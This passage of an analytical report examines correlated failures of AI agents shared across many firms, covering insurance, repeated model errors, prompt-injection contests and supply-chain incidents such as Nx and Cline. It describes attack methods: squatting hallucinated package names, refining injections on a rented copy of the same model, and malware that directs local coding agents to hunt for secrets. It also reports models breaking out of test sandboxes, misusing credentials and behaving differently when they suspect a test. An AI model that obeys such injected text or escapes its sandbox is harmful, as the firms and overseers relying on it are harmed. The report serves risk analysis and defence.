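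The study's main precedent is the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects whose lenders required cover. In 2026 dollars, the study puts the loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total economic cost at about $150 billion. The total was therefore less than three times the direct loss, whereas the AI scenario needs it to be at least twenty times. The study notes that the consequences could have been considerably worse without government intervention, and AI might be more closely tied to the wider economy than aviation was. Still, the precedent is much better evidence that a withdrawal of insurance can deepen a disaster than that losses could reach several trillion dollars.

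The study's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents and would benefit if more businesses bought specialist cover. Some people in the industry have questioned whether its warnings are overstated. These are reasons to be careful with the size of the scenario, but they don't change the arithmetic of correlation.

### Exclusions written in 2026

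Many existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay for losses they didn't factor into their premiums. In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that one of them, form CG 40 47, lets insurers exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI system that approves a run of defective products, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

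According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80 percent of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, puts the approval rate at just over 41 percent and the rejection rate below 1 percent. The approval rates probably differ because regulators had yet to decide on some filings. Both sources suggest that regulators rarely refuse. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusions, and Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that the extent of their use might stay unclear until customers renewed their policies.

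These exclusions are weak evidence that insurers fear shared faults in particular. They apply just as much to one company's chatbot defaming one person, and CSIS also attributes them to a rapid rise in lawsuits over AI. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, while a firm whose agent shut down its servers would more likely claim on its cyber policy. Insurers are reviewing cyber policies too, and *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the companies adapting their wording.

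An exclusion aimed at accumulation risk would be narrower. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at an upstream model provider while covering other AI losses. However, the cause of a loss can be hard to prove. If the hospital's agent deletes accounts, the cause could be a defect in the model or a mistake in the hospital's own settings, and without detailed logs the insurer and the hospital may be unable to tell which.

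Insurance policies often set limits for each event, so insurers must also decide what counts as one event. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers were one event or two. Insurers would face the same question if one model made similar errors at a thousand firms.

### Insurers that do write cover

Several insurers sell AI cover, which counts against the view that the risk is uninsurable. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a product that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed level. Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.

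These products show that insurers can price some individual failures. They are weaker evidence that insurers can price shared ones, because low limits protect an insurer when many customers claim at once. An insurer with 100 policies of $25 million each can lose at most $2.5 billion, however strongly the losses are correlated. Policies can also exclude the customers who share a model. According to CSIS, AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a third party's service.

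Others in the industry doubt that AI is so different. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, reported "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A colleague said Marsh was not certain that AI posed any risk the insurance market had never considered before. Marsh has an interest in this view because its clients want broad cover, but the small number of claims is still strong evidence against frequent, independent failures. It is much weaker evidence against a rare shared fault, since the 10,000-firm example would produce no claims in 99 percent of years.

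Berninger, an interviewee in the actuaries' magazine Actuarial Review, objected more directly that language models do not affect a thousand organizations at once, but added that an attacker who went from 10 attacks a week to 100 could produce something similar. This objection concerns criminals who use AI to attack more companies and does not address the companies' own agents, which already hold credentials.

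### When every firm needs help at once

A firm can suffer more when many others fail at the same time, because recovery depends on people and equipment that many firms share. The example so far has left this out by assuming that each harmed firm suffers equally in a good or a bad year. Suppose that 50 specialist teams can each restore one firm in two weeks, and that a firm loses $100,000 for every week it is down. If 10 firms fail at scattered times, each gets a team immediately and loses $200,000. If 1,000 fail in the same week, the teams need 40 weeks to repair them all. The average firm waits 19 weeks for a team and two more for the repair, so it loses $2.1 million.

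An average of 10 firms a year are harmed in both cases, but the average annual cost is $2 million when the failures are separate and $21 million when they are correlated. In this example, correlation therefore raises the average harm as well as its spread. The numbers are again illustrative, and they overstate the delay if many firms can make their own repairs.

A shared fault has the advantage that investigators need to diagnose it only once, and the provider may then be able to correct the model for everyone. But each organization would still have to look for accounts its agent had created, replace every credential the agent could have read, and restore lost data. Some would have to do this without their usual tools. The bank, for example, normally relies on its agent to restart failed servers.

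Backups can also run short when many organizations need them at once. One firm can switch to a second model provider without straining it, but if thousands switch together, the provider may lack the computing capacity to serve them all. A hospital whose systems are down can send ambulances to a neighbouring hospital only if that hospital's systems still work.

Authorities would have to choose whom to help first, probably before they knew how many organizations the fault had reached. They might also have little time. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns that AI errors can spread before an organization detects them, so organizations could be waiting for help before anyone knew what to repair.

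## Do copies of one model share mistakes and dispositions?

Copies of one model are equally likely to act in a given way in a given situation. But they don't always take the same action, and two organizations' agents are seldom in exactly the same situation. There is strong evidence that copies repeat one another's mistakes, and even models from different companies make many of the same ones. Harmful dispositions are less well studied, but they seem to change a lot from one snapshot to the next.

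### Same parameters, different actions

For each token it writes, a language model uses its parameters and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies that receive the same text can therefore produce different tokens, and one early difference can lead to a different plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, asked the same question about disconnection many times, gave a different response nearly every time. In practice the copies also receive different text, because the hospital's agent reads requests from nurses while the bank's agent reads server logs.

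Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of running a destructive command whenever it gets a certain confusing error message. If 1,000 agents get the message, about 20 will run the command, though nobody can predict which 20. These failures will happen together if a faulty software release makes the message appear everywhere on one morning, but will be spread over the year if each agent gets it on an unrelated day. So a shared disposition gives every organization the same risk in the same situation, but the failures usually coincide only when they have a common trigger.

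Average failure rates can be misleading because they don't show whether copies fail together. A model that fails in 2 percent of test runs might fail every time in two situations out of 100, or 2 percent of the time in all of them. In the first case, anyone who finds one of the two situations can make every copy fail, while in the second, no situation affects more than a few copies. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only by running the same test many times.

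### Invented software packages

The best evidence from repeated runs concerns models recommending software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI and npm. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. The average share of recommended packages that didn't exist was at least 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source models.

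The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent it never came back. Most of these mistakes were therefore either very stable or close to random, with few in between. (The prompts had already produced a mistake, so the 43 percent does not apply to coding requests in general.)

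An attacker can exploit a mistake that a model makes repeatedly. The attacker asks a popular model many coding questions, collects the package names it invents, and registers a malicious package under one of them. When a firm's agent later invents the same name and installs the package, the attacker's code runs inside the firm, possibly with the agent's access. The attacker doesn't even need to know that the firm exists. If the model invents the name every time it gets a certain kind of request, one registration can compromise every firm that makes the request.

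People install packages whose names AI models invented. Willison (2024) described a test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. The number of firms that downloaded it was probably much smaller, since one firm can download a package many times.

Newer models still invent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five recent models and found that they invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. Small models still do much worse. The eight tested in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), some of them very small, invented about 25 percent of their Python packages.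 Adding retrieved information to the prompt cut this to 11.5 percent, so an agent's scaffold can greatly affect the rate. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the figures for how often a model repeats the same invented package still come from older models.

Models from the same family often invent different package names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the invented names were each produced by only one model, even though several of the models tested came from the same families. Churilov compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that only 18 percent of their combined list of invented names came from both. The overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was 34 percent. Two firms using the same model snapshot are therefore much more exposed to the same malicious package than two firms that share only a provider.

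Still, all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, about 5 percent of the total. An attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of four providers. There is little sign that attackers do this on a large scale. Within about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. At least one of the 25 contained malware, and defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

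### Different models, same wrong answers

Models with different parameters also share some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. It measured how often pairs of models agreed on questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree simply by being right. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

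Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to both people and models. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

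They also simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty firms each ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Not all of the difference is error, because a weak applicant should rank low at every firm.

Human programmers also make the same mistakes as one another. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million random tests, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

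Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). At least two of the 48 programs they tested failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical error of finding the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of those written with the same coding tool failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55 percent of those written with different tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor.

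This was a single programming task, but Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 224 problems and twelve models. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the task rather than from shared parameters, and would remain if every organization used a different model.

### Seven models in a simulated market

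In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied actions rather than answers to questions. They had seven models trade an asset in 64 scenarios that varied the gap between the asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility, and analysts' opinions. They averaged five responses from each model to each scenario and removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained. They then measured the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

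The correlation rose with the pair's average capability, and this held for two general measures of capability unrelated to trading. Sharing a provider had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues concluded that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. They also estimated that combining more models could remove only about half the variance in this part of the models' trading, leaving the kind of floor the variance formula predicts.

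The finding about capability is more convincing because Kim and colleagues found the same thing with far more models. The finding about providers is weak. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, and a moderate effect would be easy to miss. Kim and colleagues did find a small provider effect on both leaderboards.

The correlated part of the trading is not necessarily a mistake, because two capable models might both respond sensibly to the same analysts' opinions. Averaging five responses also removes much of the random variation, so the models look more alike than they would if their actions were compared individually.

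The researchers then simulated a whole market, in which traders that all ran the same model competed with traders that bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, adding more AI traders moved the price closer to the asset's true value. But when every AI trader also read the same eight comments falsely claiming that the official estimate of that value was 25 to 30 percent too high, adding more AI traders moved the price further away. With only AI traders, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, down from 100 percent with neutral comments.

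This experiment is only weak evidence about how agents would use credentials. The AI traders had permission to trade, so the experiment could not show whether they would misuse a right or look for new ones. Their trades needed no approval, and the researchers showed every trader the false comments, which a real attacker might struggle to do. A trader can also buy slightly more or less, whereas a model may refuse outright to create a hidden administrator account. Finally, a market combines everyone's orders into a single price, so small errors in the same direction add up, while small errors by the hospital's and the bank's agents don't combine in this way.

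### When a model checks its own family's work

The bank in the earlier example gains little from having a second copy of the same model check the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes a similar argument about whole model families, in which the checker tends to overlook the kinds of flaw that the builder tends to produce. The share of tasks in which a flaw gets past both is:

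average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the builder makes more flaws in the kinds of task where the checker misses more of them. Suppose one task in ten is hard. The builder makes a flaw in half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, or 5 percent of all tasks. The checker would miss a flaw 80 percent of the time in a hard task and 10 percent of the time in an easy one, which averages 17 percent across all tasks. If the two rates were unrelated, flaws would get through in 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.85 percent of tasks. Because both rates are higher in hard tasks, flaws get through in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 percent, nearly five times as many.

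When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It often inflated the scores of models from its own company even more.

Ghanem hypothesizes that models that write, defend and attack software all fail together, but says that nobody has yet measured this directly. It seems likely to be true to some extent, given the evidence on pairs. Human reviewers are not necessarily independent either, since they may adopt the model's verdict if they read it before forming their own opinion.

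### Dispositions can change between snapshots

Most of the mistakes so far come from a lack of ability or knowledge. An agent with privileged access could also be disposed to do things it shouldn't, such as using a password it found but wasn't given. Anthropic tested for this in November 2026 by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent.

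Models in the same family can therefore have different dispositions. If 1,000 organizations' agents each faced a randomly chosen scenario from this test, about 390 would step outside the sandbox with Mythos 5 and about 31 with Mythos 5.2. When customers use different snapshots, fewer of them share the higher rate. But customers who upgrade together also change their risk together, sometimes for the worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which came between the two, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

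The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent may overstate the improvement. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The percentages also don't show whether repeated runs go wrong in the same scenarios. A rate of 3.1 percent could mean that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves every time in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them. An attacker who could recreate one of those scenarios would have a reliable method in the first case but would mostly fail in the second.

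### Systematic or erratic?

Hägele and colleagues addressed this question by asking models the same thing at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a systematic part, called bias, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and an erratic part, called variance, as when its wrong answers keep changing. The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the erratic share of their error. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

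If failures are mostly systematic, copies at different organizations will fail the same way in the same situation. An attacker can then practise on one copy and expect the result to hold for the others, and a second copy is little use as a check. However, testers can reproduce the failure and the provider can try to fix it. If failures are mostly erratic, they are harder to exploit but also harder to find in testing, and a common trigger such as a faulty software release can still make them coincide. Repetition helps more with erratic failures. In an experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

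The study drew a lot of criticism. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the study calls errors "incoherent" in a technical sense that differs from the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the experiments did not settle the study's conclusion. In replies to RobertM's post, members of the research team conceded that they had overstated some of the implications and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. This narrower quantity is close to the right one for studying copies of one model, because it measures whether repeated runs go wrong in the same way.

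However, it measures a share of the error, not the amount. Even if a model failed erratically a thousand times for every systematic failure, anyone who found the systematic failure's trigger could still set it off. The experiments also used models from 2025 on tasks that mostly had a known right answer, and none gave an agent real credentials.

Hägele and colleagues expect one kind of failure to be systematic, the kind that occurs when training rewards the wrong goal. A more capable model would pursue that goal more reliably, with less variance and less bias from other sources. They believed that their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their results don't show how common it is. Where it does occur, greater capability would make the copies' failures more alike.

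## Can one malicious input work against the same agent at many firms?

In tests, it often can. Attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model once beat the same model again at least half the time. Real incidents provide much less evidence. In three cases in 2025 and 2026, attackers tampered with ordinary software releases to put malicious instructions or unwanted software into tools that thousands of developers used, but the AI agents on those developers' machines did little of the damage.

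### How prompt injection works

A language model receives everything as text: the scaffold's instructions, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files the agent has opened. Developers train models to obey the instructions and the user, and to treat the rest as information. This training is imperfect, so a model sometimes obeys a sentence in a file as if the user had typed it. An attack that exploits this is called a prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection indirect when the instructions arrive through outside material, rather than from an attacker talking to the agent.

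The bank's agent in the earlier example reads server logs, which record what visitors send to a website, so a stranger can write in them without a password. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives a similar example in which malicious log entries lead an agent to change file permissions across a whole system. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads material from strangers, and can send messages out. The bank's agent meets the first two conditions, and the third if it can reach the internet.

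Without special access to the provider, an attacker can rent the same model snapshot the firms use, try different wordings in private until one works, and then put the text where many agents will read it, such as a popular web page or the instructions for a software package. The text may well work on the firms' agents too, but differences in their prompts and tools can make it fail. For example, an instruction to create an administrator account is useless against an agent that can't create accounts.

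### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

Amazon's Q extension adds an AI assistant to Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held a token with too broad a scope. An intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

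404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported that the added code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to wipe the user's computer. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, the prompt also instructed the assistant to delete whatever the user kept in Amazon's cloud. The newsletter put the number of installs at 950,000, and Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, mentioned speculation that a million developers could have been at risk. Both figures describe the extension's whole user base, and probably fewer people received version 1.84.0.

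A syntax error prevented the code from running, so the assistants did nothing. According to SC Media, the intruder claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. The incident shows that one badly scoped credential at a supplier can put the same instruction on a very large number of machines, but not how many models would have followed it, since none received the prompt.

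The instruction was part of the assistant's own software, so this was not prompt injection in the strict sense. An attacker who can change that software has more control than one who can only put text in a web page the assistant reads.

### The Nx packages, August 2025

Nx is a popular set of tools for building software, which developers download from the npm registry. On August 26, 2025 an attacker with a stolen publishing token released malicious versions. They stayed up for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025), who called this the first documented case of malware that used AI tools already on its victims' machines. The malware collected passwords and tokens with ordinary code. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and asked any that it found to search for files worth stealing. It then published its haul under the victims' own GitHub accounts.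 (GitHub is a website where developers store and share code.)

This incident comes closest to one input reaching the same agent at many firms, and Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured what happened. The attack leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. Wiz, a security company, examined over a thousand of these cases and found that the AI part often failed:

- About half of the victims had no AI tool installed. Most of those who did had Claude.
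- Some tools could not run because the user had no credit left or had not set them up properly.
- Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs. Gemini refused less often, but in almost a quarter of its runs a default setting that kept it inside the working folder defeated the search.
- In many other runs, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI tools got data out in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files they found contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000, so most of them were leaked by the ordinary code.

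Claude's refusals were inconsistent, partly because the attacker used at least three versions of the wording during the attack, and one change led to refusals. Wiz also noted that such safeguards do not behave the same way every time. The attacker seems to have been experimenting on real victims. Someone who first tested the wording on a rented copy might have done better, so the low success rate is only moderately reassuring.

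The npm registry took down the malicious versions and GitHub disabled the repositories that held the stolen data, but almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. The attacker used leaked tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organizations. GitHub then cancelled tokens in bulk, leaving about 5 percent valid. Wiz warned more than 50 large organizations, most of which had not known that the attack affected them. In a notice that Mondoo reproduces, the Nx maintainers told users to replace all their credentials and warned that GitHub might already have deleted the repository that would have shown them what had leaked.

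### The Cline compromise, early 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and that the agent reading it could run commands. The agent had few rights on GitHub itself. But its job shared temporary storage with the job that published Cline's nightly releases, and an intruder could use that storage to steal the publishing credentials. The agent's real access was therefore much wider than the scope the maintainers had set.

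In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan says he found the flaw and reported it to Cline on January 1. He tried several more times to reach the company without success, then published the details on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On February 17 someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

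Likhith (2026) reported in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that a monitoring service flagged the release after 14 minutes. It stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes an estimate of around 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so nearly everyone who installed the program in that period probably got the tampered version. The downloads may have gone to fewer than 4,000 machines, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly. Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the right token. Its far more popular Visual Studio Code extension was not affected.

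People disagreed about how serious this was. Cline called the added software benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists the severity as low. Likhith considered it a persistent foothold, because OpenClaw has broad access to a machine and keeps running after the user removes Cline. Cline found no evidence that the incident had exposed users' data. The attacker apparently gained the means to do serious harm at many organizations but didn't use it.

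The evidence that the intruder got in through the bug-sorting agent is strong but circumstantial. Khan called this the most obvious path but not a proven one. Krebs on Security cites the security firm grith.ai, which found that on January 28 an attacker filed a report with a hidden instruction. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists many more test reports from a suspicious account by the end of the month, and Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's release jobs from January 31.

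If that account is right, an injected instruction had to work on only one agent, at one company. Developers' machines then received OpenClaw through a normal installation, with no model needing to follow the instruction. This is propagation rather than common-mode failure, and it resembles older attacks on software suppliers. An agent with access to a supplier's releases can therefore give attackers a route into thousands of organizations, even ones that use no AI.

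### Two public contests

With support from AI developers and government institutes, the security company Gray Swan has run large contests in which members of the public try to make AI agents misbehave. The agents worked in simulated settings such as a medical office, a shop or a code repository. The first contest ran in March and April 2025 and allowed both direct and indirect attacks. The second allowed only indirect injections, and in most scenarios the attacker also had to stop the agent from revealing in its answer that anything had gone wrong.

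| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In both contests, a little over 3 percent of attempts succeeded, and participants succeeded against every model. In the first, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 percent, where a session could include several attempts. When the aim was a forbidden action rather than forbidden information or text, indirect injections succeeded in 36.8 percent of sessions. This is worrying for agents with privileged access, because their purpose is to take actions.

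Attacks in the second contest succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 percent against Kimi K2, an open-weight model, and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would be higher if the attacks had not also had to stay hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, including those where its answer revealed the attack. Of the three types of agent, coding agents were the least vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 2.5 percent of attempts. This is mildly reassuring because most business spending on agents seems to go to coding.

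Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's capability, measured by its score on a hard science test, was only weakly related to how often attacks on it succeeded, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. A provider whose models resist injection well can therefore lower the risk for all its customers, which counts in favour of concentration.

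### Does an attack that worked once work again?

An attack can work almost every time against a model even when the average success rate of attacks on it is low. The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the second contest. Khan copied Cline's repository, paid for access to the same model, and tried an injection on the copy. The agent complied in every attempt. Khan didn't report the number of attempts, and the request looked like a routine step in the agent's job, which made it hard to recognize as an attack. Still, someone with an ordinary customer account could develop a reliable attack without touching the target.

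Dziemian and colleagues tested more systematically whether attacks work repeatedly. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, including the ones on which the attacks had originally succeeded. Many failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was similar.

This figure is the most useful one for estimating reach. Suppose a malicious text gets to 1,000 agents that run on the same snapshot and are in the same situation. At the 0.5 percent average for Claude Opus 4.5, about 5 would obey it. But that average includes failed attempts, which an attacker would discard. If the text had already worked once, 500 or more would obey it. An attacker who tested each text repeatedly could keep only the most reliable ones.

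Real situations are rarely identical, though, and the contest made attacks easier. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Assuming that attackers know this much is fairly realistic for an open-source project like Cline, whose public files showed the agent's model, prompt and tools, but much less realistic for the hospital or the bank, which keep those details private.

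### Other tasks and other models

An attacker who wants to reach both the hospital and the bank needs a text that works on different tasks. In the second contest, one template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 successful versions, which were almost identical. The first contest produced a similar template that worked in 58 percent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B.

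These templates needed small changes for each task, mainly to name the harmful action. They make it easy to attack many firms one at a time, but they are weaker evidence that a single fixed text, posted in one place, would make the hospital's agent create an account and the bank's agent send out its keys.

Attacks also transfer between models, though unevenly. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker would therefore get the widest reach by developing attacks on the most resistant model. Using a second provider gives a firm little protection against such attacks, but more against those developed on a weak model. The sample of 44 is small, and transfer may look more common than it is because participants could adapt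 a successful attack from one model for use on another.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same asymmetry. It also reported that models from one provider tended to share weaknesses, and concluded that there was a risk of correlated failures across AI systems. With invented package names, by contrast, even models from the same family often made different mistakes. This difference may exist because resistance to injection depends heavily on safety training, which a developer probably applies in much the same way to all its models.

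### Blocking an attack for everyone

Once an attack is public, a supplier can protect many customers with one change, so a text that would have worked at many firms may fail at all of them a month later. In 2026 researchers told AWS about another flaw in the Q extension, which let a malicious code repository run commands on a developer's machine. AWS released a fix 22 days later, and most users received it automatically, according to SC Media. Providers can also train a model to resist known attacks or filter them out before the model reads them. Gray Swan gave developers in the second contest the attacks on their own models so that they could do this.

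This helps only after someone notices the attack and the supplier responds. Cline left the private report unanswered for 39 days, then acted less than an hour after Khan published the flaw. An attacker who expects a fix also has a reason to use an attack everywhere at once, before anyone can block it. That would make failures more likely to coincide.

A fix may stop one wording of an attack without removing the underlying weakness. In the second contest, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Nobody repaired the models during the contest, so it doesn't show how attackers would fare against a provider that kept responding. Old attacks can be much less effective against newer models. Of the saved attacks, 16 percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45 percent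 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants had not had a chance to write attacks specifically for Gemini 3 Pro.

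## What happened when one software supplier reached thousands of organizations?

A supplier with privileged access can carry a fault or an intruder into thousands of organizations, as happened on a small scale in the Cline compromise. Usually far fewer organizations suffer serious harm than are exposed to it. The four larger cases below are the best evidence of what happens when many organizations give the same outsider access, because the suppliers and investigators published figures. The harm in these cases didn't come from an AI model's behaviour.

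### SolarWinds, 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks. Orion typically runs on a server that can reach much of the customer's network, and customers install its updates because they trust SolarWinds.

Intruders broke into the automated system that turned Orion's source code into a finished product. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they inserted their malware during this step rather than in the source code, so a programmer reviewing the code would have seen nothing wrong. They practised in October 2019, then planted the real malware in versions released between March and June 2020. The United States attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, SecurityWeek reported.

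Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version of SolarWinds' software, but the company later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the malware could not contact its operators. Network records suggested that very few of the remaining customers had servers that communicated with the intruders. SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a low number, but a White House official gave a similar count of nine federal agencies and about 100 private organizations, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*.

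The intruders pursued roughly one in 180 of the customers that downloaded the malware. They could choose carefully because, as Krebs on Security (2020) pointed out, by March they probably knew which customers were worth attacking and perhaps in what order. The victims included the US Treasury and Commerce departments, so the small number of victims is a poor measure of the damage.

The spying went unnoticed for almost nine months, according to Stubbs and Satter of Reuters. The security company FireEye then discovered the tampering while investigating a breach of its own network. The US government ordered users to disconnect the software, and SolarWinds released a first fix within days. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds since about January 2019 or earlier.

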